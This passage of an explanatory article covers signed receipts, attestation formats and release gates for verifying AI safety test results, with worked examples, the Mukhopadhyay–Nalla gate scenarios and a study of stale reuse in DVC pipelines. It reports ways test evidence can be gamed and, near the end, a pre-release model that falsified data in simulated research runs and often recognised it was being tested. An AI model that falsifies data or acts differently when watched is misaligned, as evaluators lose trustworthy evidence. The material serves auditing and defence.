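Because the rule is deterministic, anyone with the same facts and the same rule gets the same decision. Salfeld-Nebgen wants the record to show which rule applied, but the fields he lists for each log entry don't include a version or hash of the rule. If the company later raises the 80% to 90%, an auditor who reruns an old decision with the current rule could wrongly conclude that the program made a mistake.

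### Signed receipts for policy decisions

Anyone relying on a log entry has to trust the company that keeps the log. In two papers from 2026, the program therefore issues a signed *receipt* for a decision, which the recipient can keep and later compare with the log.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) ties each decision to the policy's ID, its version and the SHA-256 hash of its source text. The program that makes the decision reads the same bytes that it hashes, so a caller can't attach the name of one policy to the logic of another. The program writes a record with a sequence number and signs a receipt for it. Later it groups the records into a hash tree and signs the root, so an auditor can check that the record behind a receipt is in the tree.

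Beshane's main concern is the moment at which the program may claim that a record exists. If it answers first and saves the record afterwards, a crash in between destroys the evidence of a decision that has already taken effect. If it waits for the disk, every request takes longer. Each receipt therefore states whether the record was safely stored. Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads:

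| Mode | Record stored before the answer? | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | No record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered receipt | No, and the receipt states this | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Receipt after data sync | Yes | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Receipt after full sync | Yes | 16.0 ms | 244 |

The program ran more than 100 times slower with safe storage than with buffering. Adding threads did not help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Sixteen milliseconds is hardly noticeable next to the time a large model takes to answer, but about 240 decisions a second would be too few for a busy service with only one such program. The test used one simple text-matching policy on one computer, so the figures could be quite different for other policies or computers.

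Beshane acknowledges that an earlier paper on the same system reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, and that he removed its "dummy" proof circuit. He writes that a signature shows that a trusted key signed a statement, but does not prove that a model or a policy program ran correctly. The system also doesn't verify the model name, user name or time that a caller supplies, so a receipt that names model M shows only that the caller said it was using M.

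*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) builds receipts for the actions of two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before an agent runs a command or edits a file, CATP checks the action against a local policy. It saves hashes of the policy and the action, together with the decision, before giving permission. The later receipt copies these hashes from the saved entry instead of recomputing them, since somebody may have edited the policy in the meantime. When Zhou replaced the policy after a decision and tried to sign a receipt against the new one, CATP blocked the signing.

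A receipt can have a valid signature and still be wrong. Zhou prepared 13 test cases, most of them with a deliberate inconsistency, and signed them with a genuine key. CATP's verifier accepted five that it should have rejected. In each of the five, one field (the decision, tool, reason, matching rule or time) did not match the log entry that the receipt referred to. After Zhou made the verifier compare these fields with the log, it gave the right answer in all 13 cases.

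His tests also show that the same policy can have different effects in different programs. A rule against writing to a folder called `secrets/` blocked Claude Code but not Codex, because Codex sends its edits in a form without a separate field for the file path. The policy blocked a destructive command in the form of a list in Codex but not in Claude Code, though Claude Code doesn't normally send commands in that form. The policy's hash would be the same in both programs, so to record what a rule did, an evaluator also needs the versions of the agent and of the software that connects it to the policy.

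Checking a policy and saving the record added about 85 ms to each action, and verifying a receipt took about 174 ms. In eight scripted tests with the real agents, the system blocked every action that the policy denied. These safeguards depend on a trustworthy computer and signing key. Zhou claims only that a receipt authenticates a decision, not that the agent carried out the reported action.

### Does it help to hash a vague policy?

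A sceptic might object that this precision is wasted on safety frameworks. A rule that requires two approvals applies the same way every time, but safety frameworks contain phrases such as "strong argument" and "significant lead". If a developer can interpret these phrases as it likes, it hardly matters whether outsiders can prove the exact wording.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports part of this objection. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling quite precisely. If the baseline is a ninefold improvement in a year, double the pace means an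 81-fold improvement in a year, because two years at the baseline rate would give 9 × 9.

People still reached different conclusions from the same text:

- In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the report.
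- By METR's calculation, Anthropic's own private figures imply a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed in July.
- Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November that it looked as if the threshold had already been crossed, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

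Anthropic then changed its answer within eight days, although the policy stayed the same. On 2 November 2026 it told the US financial regulator that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, as Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also reported. Zinner explains that Anthropic based the new answer on what it expects from future models, which the words "observe or expect" allow. The day before giving that answer, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the trend.

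A hash could not have settled the disagreement, but it would have ruled out the explanation that people were reading different texts. That was a real possibility, because the threshold had changed in April and again in July. A hash would also stop a developer from resolving an awkward case by quietly rewriting the sentence in question. The objection that a hash doesn't fix an interpretation is correct, but without a fixed text nobody can tell whether a rule has been reinterpreted or replaced.

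The developer should record the interpretation separately when it makes the decision. For the research threshold, that record would state whether Anthropic relied on observed or expected progress, which measure and baseline it used, how much of the acceleration it attributed to AI, who decided, and who disagreed. Some of this may be confidential. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models, so the public can't judge the basis for the November decision. Anthropic could still publish a hash of those forecasts now, so that an auditor could later check that nobody had rewritten them to fit later events.

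## How is a result tied to a model and a policy?

To tie a result to model M and a policy, the tester writes the hash of M's weights, the hash of the policy and the result into one document and signs all of it. Changing any part then invalidates the signature. Separate hashes and a timestamp wouldn't show that M passed the test, because someone could put the genuine hash of M next to a genuine result for a different model. Software developers already have formats for such signed documents, and testers of AI systems can reuse much of them.

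### The SLSA verification summary

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification for showing where software came from and how it was built. In the format SLSA recommends, an attestation is a statement in a signed envelope, like an OMS model signature. The statement identifies a *subject* by its hash and gives information about it, such as a verdict, in a *predicate*. A program can check the signature and find the right subject even if it can't interpret the predicate.

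One SLSA predicate, the *verification summary*, records that somebody checked an artifact against a policy. A customer who trusts the verifier can rely on the verdict without seeing the evidence behind it, which the developer may want to keep confidential. These are its main fields in version 1.1 of the specification, with possible entries for M:

| Field | Content | Status | Entry for M |
|---|---|---|---|
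| `subject` | Name and hash of the artifact | Required | M's configuration |
| `verifier` | Who checked it, and optionally with which software versions | Required | The outside tester |
| `timeVerified` | Time of the check | Optional | 12 March |
| `resourceUri` | Address that identifies the resource the artifact belongs to | Required | M's entry in the developer's catalogue |
| `policy` | Address and hash of the policy | Address required, hash recommended | Release policy, version 1 |
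| `inputAttestations` | Hashes of the signed evidence | Optional | The signed test result |
| `verificationResult` | PASSED or FAILED | Required | PASSED |
| `verifiedLevels` | The SLSA level that the artifact reached | Required | A custom label |

The last field needs a custom label because SLSA's own levels grade how securely people made the software, not how it behaves.

Under SLSA, anyone relying on a summary must also verify the signature, compare the subject's hash with that of the artifact they have, and check the format, address, result and level. They must then check that the signer is entitled to speak for the named verifier. For instance, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's. In M's case, this check would stop the developer from signing a verdict in the outside tester's name.

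SLSA does not require customers to check the policy or the time. It leaves both to an optional step for checking any additional fields that matter to the user. This is tolerable for ordinary software because SLSA defines its levels publicly, so a customer can look up what level 3 means. AI safety tests have no such common scale, so the meaning of "PASSED" depends entirely on the policy. A customer who follows only the mandatory steps could accept a pass under a policy with a 50% pass mark. Checking the policy's hash should therefore be mandatory for AI tests.

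### When a record keeps only the policy's address

SLSA's rule on that hash has changed between versions. Version 0.2 required the policy's address and made its hash optional. The text of version 1.0 called for only the address, although its example also included a hash. Since version 1.1, SLSA has recommended the hash. Version 1.1 also made the time of verification optional, which 1.0 had required. SLSA (2025) describes version 1.2, released in November 2025, as backwards compatible with 1.1, so a summary without the policy's hash presumably still conforms.

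A signature on such a summary covers the address but not the document at that address. Suppose the tester signs a pass for M on 12 March, when the page sets a pass mark of 95%, and the developer later changes the page to 97%. The signature remains valid, but a reader who opens the page would conclude that M had met the stricter standard or, if the record also gives the score of 950 out of 1,000, that the tester had made a mistake. A dishonest developer could put a lenient policy at the address for an hour, obtain the signature, and then restore the strict one. If the record included the document's hash, the reader could tell in both cases that the page no longer matches.

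Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes a commercial product whose summaries already record both a policy's address and its SHA-256 hash. The address in its example ends in `build-gate` and contains no version number, so only the hash identifies the policy's version.

That example also shows that a record can look complete but identify nothing. It gives the policy the same hash as the software package the policy governs, and its hash for the supporting evidence is that of an empty file. These hashes are obviously placeholders, but a program that checks only their length and format would accept them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends an automatic check that fails a test run if a hash doesn't lead to a stored file, if the record relies on a changeable name such as `main`, or if the version of the scoring software is missing.

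### The in-toto test result

The verification summary contains a verdict but has no field for the test that produced it. The in-toto test-result predicate can record that test. It consists of the overall result, a web address, lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning, and a `configuration` field, which lists components that can each have a name, an address and a hash. A tester could enter M's system prompt, safety classifier and data set there as separate components.

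The format suits ordinary software tests, each of which passes or fails. A tester of M could list the 950 refused requests as passed and the other 50 as failed, but the format has no field for the 95% that makes this a pass overall, or for the policy.

The two formats work better together. The tester signs a test result that lists M's components, and the verifier puts the hash of that signed result in the summary's `inputAttestations` field. A reader can then trace the signed summary to the matching test result, and from there to the exact system prompt. If anyone replaces the prompt or edits the test result, one of the hashes stops matching. But `inputAttestations` is optional, and if the verifier leaves it out, the signed summary doesn't identify the test result behind its verdict.

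### A record for an AI safety test

If no existing predicate fits, SLSA advises people to create a new one. It also lets them add fields to the verification summary, but programs that read the summary must ignore any field they don't recognise. If a tester used an extra field to say that a pass holds only with the safety classifier on, standard software would ignore that condition and accept the pass. A new predicate type is safer because a program that doesn't recognise it won't treat the result as an unconditional pass.

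Such a record for the test of M on 12 March might look like this, with shortened, invented hashes:

```
subject
  M as tested           sha256:c0f1...

system under test
  weights               sha256:11aa...  (root hash)
  system prompt         sha256:22bb...
  safety classifier     sha256:33cc...  blocks at a score of 0.5
  sampling              temperature 0, at most 1,000 tokens
  serving software      sha256:44dd...

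test
  harness               commit 55ee..., no uncommitted changes
  data set              sha256:66ff...  1,000 requests
  grader                sha256:77ab...  (model, prompt, settings)

policy
  version               Release policy, version 1
  address               /policies/release/1
  hash                  sha256:88bc...

result
  refusals              950 of 1,000
  pass mark             95%
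  verdict               PASSED
  all replies           sha256:99cd...

times
  started               2026-03-12 09:00 UTC
  finished              2026-03-12 11:40 UTC

signature of the outside tester over everything above
trusted timestamp on the signature: 2026-03-12 11:42 UTC
```

The subject is the hash of a manifest that lists the five entries under "system under test". If it were the hash of the weights alone, a customer who ran those weights without the safety classifier would find a matching hash, even though M refuses only 89% of the requests without it. The signature and the timestamp come last because a signature can't be part of the bytes it covers.

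The hash of all the replies lets other people regrade the test. If the tester used the careless grader that stops reading at an apology, someone else could confirm that the 1,000 replies match the hash, regrade them, and get 91%.

A real record would need more detail in places. If the grader is a language model, *Inference for Reasoning Models* calls for recording its revision, prompt and sampling settings, and the order in which it sees the answers. The record should also specify which replies the testers excluded and how they calculated the uncertainty. Other proposals require less. The evaluation records in *PAL*M* (2026) link the model, its tokenizer and the test data set to the score. Their definition doesn't mention a policy, so such a record would establish that M scored 95% but not whether that score satisfied the policy.

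An outsider who tests M over the internet can't compute the hashes of its weights or its classifier. They would have to copy those values from the developer, and their signature would then cover entries they hadn't checked. So the record should state which entries come from the tester and which from the developer.

### What evaluation tools record

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), logs every test in detail. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes the log format, which covers the test much more fully than the system being tested.

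| Part of the record | Illustrative record | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash | Model name and settings |
| System prompt | Hash | Full text, if the tester supplied it |
| Safety classifier | Hash and threshold | No field of its own |
| Harness | Commit | Commit, a flag for uncommitted changes, package versions |
| Data set | Hash | Name, location and question IDs, with the questions in full |
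| Grader | Hash | Name and settings |
| Policy | Version, address and hash | No field for a release policy |
| Times | Start, finish and trusted timestamp | Start and finish |
| Signature | Yes | No field |

The Inspect log includes some information that the illustrative record lacks. It lists any settings that someone changed during the run, so a reader doesn't have to assume that the settings stayed the same. It also shows when a fallback model answered instead of the one the tester requested. If a fallback model answered 50 of M's 1,000 requests, a single hash for M's weights would be wrong for those 50 answers, and the illustrative record has no field for recording the substitution.

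A team could add the missing hashes to the log's free-form metadata, but the log would still be an ordinary file that people can rewrite. Inspect's functions for correcting scores record the old value, who changed it and why. This history is useful among honest colleagues, but it is stored in the same file, and UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. Signing and timestamping the finished log would fix most of this. A later correction would then need a new signed log, which could cite the hash of the old one.

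Other tools have the same gap. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, says that its reports are unsigned and that any party in the chain could edit them. Its developers plan to add hashes and separate signatures. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none cryptographically signs its results. It concludes that cryptographic attestation of results still needs research and development. That seems a little pessimistic if it includes merely signing a report, since the software for that exists. It is harder to make the signature show that the test took place as described.

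### When is a record valid for a release?

A complete, signed record can still be the wrong one to rely on, because it may be a year old or describe an earlier version of the model. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) define when a release gate (the check that decides whether a release may go ahead) should accept a record.

They call the proposed release a *candidate*. It consists of hashed files, a deployment context (what people will use the system for, where, and at what level of risk) and the hash of the policy under which the developer built it. A *control* is a required check, such as M's refusal test. For each control, the policy contains a *contract* that lists the control's dependencies (everything its result is supposed to depend on), the maximum age of the evidence and the keys that may sign it.

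A record is valid for a candidate if it meets six conditions:

1. The signature belongs to a key that the contract authorises for this control.
2. The record contains the hash of the control's contract, and this matches the contract in the active policy.
3. The record's hash of the deployment context matches the candidate's context.
4. The record lists exactly the dependencies that the contract declares, and the hash of each matches the candidate's version.
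5. The record has not expired. With *t* for the present time, *t*ₑ for the time of the test and τ for the maximum age, this means *t* ≤ *t*ₑ + τ.
6. The result is a pass.

If the maximum age were 30 days, M's test of 12 March would count until 11 April.

The gate may release the candidate only if the candidate has a valid record for every control that is mandatory at its risk level and references the active policy. The second requirement is π(candidate) = π(active), where π is the policy's hash.

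The candidate names the whole policy, but each record names only its own control's contract, so that a change to one control doesn't force the developer to replace the results for the others. Suppose a policy has nine controls and the developer shortens the maximum age for the privacy test. The policy now has a new hash. If every record named the whole policy, all nine results would become invalid, even though eight of the controls hadn't changed. Under Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's rule, the developer issues a candidate that names the new policy, rechecks the privacy test, and keeps the other eight results.

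The rule has a gap, though, because a contract as defined doesn't include the pass mark. If version 2 of M's policy raises the mark from 95% to 97% and changes nothing else, the contract for the refusal test keeps its hash. The developer could then issue a new candidate that names version 2 and attach the old record, which still has the status "pass". All six conditions would hold, although M refused only 95% of the requests. To prevent this, the developer can write the pass mark into the contract or declare it as a dependency. Alternatively, the gate can compare the score itself with the current mark instead of using the recorded verdict.

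### Nine manipulations of a release gate

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that checks these conditions and compared it with two simpler designs. Both simpler designs resemble common practice.

The first relies on the *planner*, the program that decides which tests to repeat after a change. The gate releases the candidate if every test the planner chose has passed. The second looks for a signed pass for every mandatory control and compares the candidate's policy hash with the active policy's. It doesn't check who signed the record or which files, contract and context it belongs to.

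Each scenario started from a release with complete and valid evidence. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then changed the system and, in nine scenarios, added a manipulation or fault that should stop the release.

| Manipulation or fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a test that the change made necessary | Released | Released | Stopped |
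| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Someone edits a failing privacy result to a pass | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| Model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Evidence is too old | Stopped | Released | Stopped |
| Policy changed before the release | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| High-risk system claims to be low-risk | Released | Released | Stopped |
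| A mandatory test never took place | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| An undeclared dependency changed | Released | Released | Released |
| **Stopped** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The gate that relies on the planner stopped the old evidence only because the planner detected the expiry and reran the test, which then failed. All three gates correctly released two legitimate candidates and stopped one whose test had genuinely failed.

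In the scenario with the changed policy, the developer planned and tested the candidate under one policy, but a new policy took effect before the release. This is M's situation on 20 March, when version 2 was already in force. The candidate still carries the old policy's hash, so it is stopped by the two gates that compare this hash with that of the active policy. The gate that relies on the planner checks only that all the scheduled tests have passed, which they have.

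When the model team certified its own work, its signature was valid and its key was in the list of known keys, but the policy didn't authorise that key for this control. The signature-only gate checked the signature's validity but not whether the signer was authorised.

A developer might also understate a system's risk, because fewer tests are mandatory at lower levels. The full gate treats the risk classification as a control with its own signed record, which contains the hash of the deployment context. If the developer changes the declared level, the context gets a different hash and the record no longer matches.

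A change to an undeclared dependency passed every gate. The developer changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compares, but the test's contract didn't list that definition as a dependency, so the old fairness result still matched everything the gate checked. The same would happen to M if its contract omitted the safety classifier's threshold and the developer raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, making the classifier block fewer requests. A better signature or hash wouldn't help, because the gate wouldn't be checking the threshold. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also found many undeclared dependencies in 714 public machine-learning pipelines, so the problem also occurs in practice.

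Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote both the gate and the scenarios, and each manipulation the gate stopped breaks one of the conditions they had built it to check, so eight out of nine isn't a success rate against real attackers. The test does show how much the two simpler designs miss. The extra checks add very little time, since the full gate usually took less than half a millisecond with nine controls.

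### False measurements

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that authorised testers report what they measured. If M's tester typed in "950 of 1,000" without running the test, the record could still meet all six conditions. SLSA likewise warns that a verification summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised, for example by a malicious insider.

The same limit applies to tests that run automatically. According to openSUSE's copy of the manual for GitHub's attestation tool, the process that produced an attestation can't manipulate the signing certificate or the verified timestamps, but users can often control the contents of the predicate, which is where a test score would be. A reader can therefore be fairly sure who made the attestation and when, but has to trust that the score is correct.

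Keeping the replies as evidence makes a result harder to fake. If the record contains the hash of all the replies, a tester who invents the score also has to invent 1,000 plausible replies. For many hosted models, Inspect logs the provider's identifiers for requests and replies, so the provider could look them up and detect any that were invented. This check is less reassuring when the provider also developed the model being tested. A policy could instead require records from two independent testers who sign with different keys.

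### Missing runs

A developer can also mislead people with accurate records. Suppose M's true refusal rate for harmful requests is 94% and the pass mark is 95%. In a test of 1,000 randomly drawn requests, M would reach 950 refusals by luck about one time in ten. If the developer commissions ten such tests with fresh requests, the chance that M passes at least one is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The developer can then present the record of a passing test and withhold the others.

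The full gate would accept this. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's definition requires one valid record for each control and doesn't count failed records against successful ones. The nine failures would make no difference even if the developer submitted them.

Registering runs beforehand addresses this. Before each test, the tester records a run number, the hashes of the system, the test and the policy, and the planned number of requests in a transparency log. Afterwards, the tester adds the result under the same number. The gate then accepts only registered runs and requires the outcome of every run registered for that system. If ten runs were registered but only one had a result, that would be an obvious warning sign. If all ten had results but only one was a pass, an auditor could see that M had probably been lucky.

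*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for public agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. When an agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of the approved hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt and software, and publishes the list in a public log, so it can't quietly redefine the correct configuration after seeing the applications. For M, registration would do the same for the test plan. It would also fit easily into existing practice, because *Inference for Reasoning Models* already advises testers to create the record when they launch a run and complete it at the end.

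The registration must also cover interrupted runs. Inspect can display scores while a test is running, so a tester could see M falling behind, cancel the test and start again, blaming the network. Inspect logs cancelled runs too, but the tester can delete that log, whereas an entry in a public log would remain. Testers can also mark individual answers as invalid, and in some set-ups Inspect then automatically retries the affected tests. A repeat can be legitimate, for example after a server crash. The plan should therefore list in advance the faults that justify a repeat, and the result should include the number of repeats.

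Nobody can force a developer to register the rehearsals it runs on its own computers, so it could test M privately as often as it liked and register a run only when it felt confident. But if the tester draws the requests after registration, using a value that nobody could have known earlier, a lucky rehearsal doesn't raise M's chance of passing the registered run, which is still only one in ten. The developer could learn from the rehearsals that M falls just short, and might then improve M before the registered run, which is what the policy is for.

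## When does a result carry over to another version?

A release gate that requires an exact match would reject the result of M's refusal test after any edit to the configuration. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in M's system prompt on 13 March, the record of 12 March no longer matches the system up for release. Repeating every test after every such edit would be safe but expensive.

The alternative is to reuse a result as long as nothing it depends on has changed. If the developer replaces only the data for M's privacy test, they can reuse the refusal result. This rule relies on the list of dependencies in each test's contract.

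### When reuse and a full rerun agree

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, whose release gate checks signed records against such lists, work out when reuse leads to the same release decision as running every mandatory test again. For a test *k*, let D(*k*) be the dependencies that the policy declares. Let D\*(*k*) be the smallest set of inputs (files, settings, code and environment) whose values can change the test's decision. The declaration is *sound* if it contains all of them:

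D\*(*k*) ⊆ D(*k*)

A list that is too long causes unnecessary reruns but no wrong decisions. Reuse and a full rerun give the same decision under four conditions:

1. Every mandatory test has a sound declaration.
2. The developer identifies each declared dependency by its hash, or the policy specifies which differences don't count.
3. Each test's decision follows deterministically from its declared inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
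4. The gate enforces the conditions for valid evidence, such as an authorised signature and an unexpired date.

The proof has two cases. A test without a valid record has to run under either approach. A test with a valid record has the same declared inputs as when it ran. If the declaration is sound, no other input can affect the decision, so a new run would give the same decision.

The third condition seems too lenient for tests that involve chance. If M's true refusal rate is exactly 95%, a new run of 1,000 requests will fall short of 950 refusals nearly half the time. The new run would then fail where the stored run passed, although nothing had changed, including the pass mark. For such a test, a reused result can be as good evidence as a new run, but it can't guarantee that a new run would give the same verdict.

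The declarations have to list every dependency because, as the comparison of the three gates showed, a change to an undeclared one goes unnoticed. Suppose the list for M's refusal test omits the grader, and on 13 March the testers replace the careless grader with one that reads to the end. The gate accepts the old result of 95% and releases M, but a full rerun would give 91%, which would block the release.

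### Reuse in 714 public pipelines

To find out how often such lists are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine-learning pipelines. A DVC project divides its work into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. The developers list each stage's command, dependencies, parameters and outputs in a file. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or something on its list has changed, or if it uses the output of another stage that must rerun. In the study, each stage's output stands in for a test result.

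Mukhopadhyay and Nalla began with 3,524 candidate repositories in October 2026. They dropped those without a usable pipeline, those with fewer than ten analysable commits, and copies of other projects. This left 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits. They set these filters before looking at any results.

For each commit, their software compared the project with its previous state and worked out which stages DVC would rerun. It also traced each stage's dependencies independently of DVC, by following imports from the stage's script through other code files and noting any configuration files named in the code. It counted a *stale reuse* when any of these files had changed in a way that mattered to the code but DVC would have kept the old output. It ignored changes to comments and formatting.

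DVC's rule would have avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but in 3.3% of commits it would have reused at least one stale result. These commits came from 218 pipelines, or 31% of the total.

Both rates depend on what people were changing. In 18% of commits, they changed only documentation, which never made a result stale. Among commits that changed code, 8.9% led to stale reuse. A team that changes its code before every release should probably expect a rate closer to 8.9%.

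Evaluation stages, which produce the evidence for a release, had the highest rate of stale results. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. These categories are approximate because the software identified evaluation stages by words such as "test" or "score" in their names and commands.

The lists were often incomplete. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that run a Python script left out at least one local code file they depend on, and 6% of stages left out the script itself. Most of these omissions rarely matter, because an unlisted file seldom changes unless a listed one changes too.

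Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared DVC's rule with four others. In the last column, a result also counts as stale if someone changed the files that specify the software environment, such as Python library versions.

| Rule | Stages executed | Commits with stale reuse | Including environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the developers' lists (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
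| Add imported code automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if an unlisted code, configuration or environment file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding the imported code automatically removes most of the measured stale reuse and requires 1.8 percentage points more executions. The improvement is partly a result of how the study measures it, because the software adds files by following imports and the study detects stale results largely by following the same imports. Both methods can miss a dependency if a program chooses at run time which code to load. The 0.4% stale-reuse rate is therefore a lower bound, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla acknowledge for all their stale-reuse rates.

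### Did the missing dependencies matter?

A changed file doesn't necessarily change a result, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined a random sample of 40 stale reuses by hand. In 36 cases, the stage did depend on something missing from its list. The other four were errors by their software. In 14 of the 36, the change could plausibly have altered the stage's output. For example, one project had rewritten the system prompt of the AI agents it was benchmarking, and another had changed a model's learning-rate schedule. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as new logging code or an unused constant.

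Together, the audit and the replay suggest that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was plausibly wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 cases. The 95% interval for the share of plausibly material changes is 22% to 50%.

One of the affected pipelines is published by the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses it to value homes for property tax. Until August 2024, the lists for the pipeline's stages did not include the R scripts that the stages run. On 24 January 2024, someone replaced the function `pmin` with `pmax` in one line of the evaluation script. The old line capped estimated values at 1, so it would have turned an estimate of 300,000 into 1. The new line raises any estimate below 1 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The script uses these values to calculate how uniform and fair the assessments are.

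Because the script wasn't on the list, DVC's standard command would have kept the statistics from the old line. In the replay, 83 of the 264 commits before the office completed its lists had stale reuse, 50 of them involving the evaluation stage. None of the 141 commits afterwards did. The office's staff chose the remedy that the study recommends, which is some independent evidence that the omission was a real problem. However, they could have forced a rerun, so the replay does not show that the office published wrong statistics.

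Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to measure the effect directly by running stale stages before and after the change. They sampled 40 of the 124 events that looked feasible. Only three gave a usable comparison, and the output changed in one. That project predicts which customers will leave, and someone had added 13 features to a configuration file that was missing from the stage's list. In four other events, two runs of the same old version gave different outputs, so a comparison would have been meaningless. Most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or code errors. Three cases are too few to estimate how often stale results are wrong, but the failures show how little of a public pipeline other people can run from what it declares.

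The sample also limits how far the study's results apply to AI companies. Many public DVC projects are coursework or hobbies, and a commit is usually a much smaller change than a release. Only 22 of the projects had at least five stars on GitHub, a rough sign of outside interest. Among these, DVC's rule executed 46.4% of stages, so reuse avoided much less work than in the full sample. Stale reuse occurred in 3.0% of commits, similar to the full sample, but the interval runs from 0.6% to 10.3%. Companies may be either more or less careful than these projects about declaring their dependencies.

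### Spot checks

A developer can look for missing dependencies by rerunning a random share of the tests whose results it would otherwise reuse. If it rechecks each reused result with probability *r*, and a missing dependency affects *n* releases, the error escapes every check with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each release has a 10% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none of 20 releases is rechecked is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 20%, it is about 1%. Even if a check eventually finds an error, the developer may already have released several versions based on a stale result, because at 10% the first recheck comes after ten releases on average.

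The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes the error. If only 35% of reruns give a different result, in line with the audit, the chance of missing the error over 20 releases rises to (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)²⁰, or about 49%.

The benefit of spot checks depends on what the developer does after finding an error. In simulations on the real histories, rechecking 10% of reused stages and adding each missing dependency to its list reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22%, even if every rerun exposed the problem, because people kept creating new files that nobody listed. Switching the whole project to automatic lists after the first error reduced the number by 55%, and using automatic lists from the start reduced it by 87%. It is therefore best to treat a failed spot check as a sign that the other lists are incomplete too.

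### Tests on another version of the model

Readers of a frontier developer's release report usually have no list of dependencies to check, so they have to judge for themselves whether the tested model is close enough to the released one for the results to carry over. An early checkpoint or a special variant can differ considerably from the released model.

In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released different weights to the public. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers assumed the score belonged to the released model. When LMArena later added the released weights, they ranked around thirtieth. The original score showed that Meta could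 tune a version of Maverick to please voters, but it did not predict the rank of the model people could download.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused similar confusion in 2026, but the tested version was the weaker one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some outsiders tested an early checkpoint, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version on 7 April. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. People who said that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 could have been right if they meant the early checkpoint.

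METR labels its result "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Since the estimate is a lower bound and the later version was apparently stronger, the result probably carries over to that version.

A finding that a model *can't* do something is much less likely to carry over. In reporting AISI's results for GPT-5.5, Digital Today said that no AI model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. According to Epoch, AISI later found that the April version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A model can also fail because the test budget is too small. In another simulation, AISI found that models kept making progress as it allowed them more tokens.

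Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra also worked on pre-release versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a "near-final, representative version". In one simulated research task, this version falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain what changed afterwards or how anyone established that the version was representative. Apollo doubts that the low rate is substantial evidence about the alignment of even the version it tested, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had little time.

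SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested several configurations of Astra, including one that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Astra's scores of about 58% on two virology tests came from an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, but its result for reproducing published biological AI models came from the version trained not to refuse, so readers can't simply combine these results into a profile of one model.

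### One model with different safeguards

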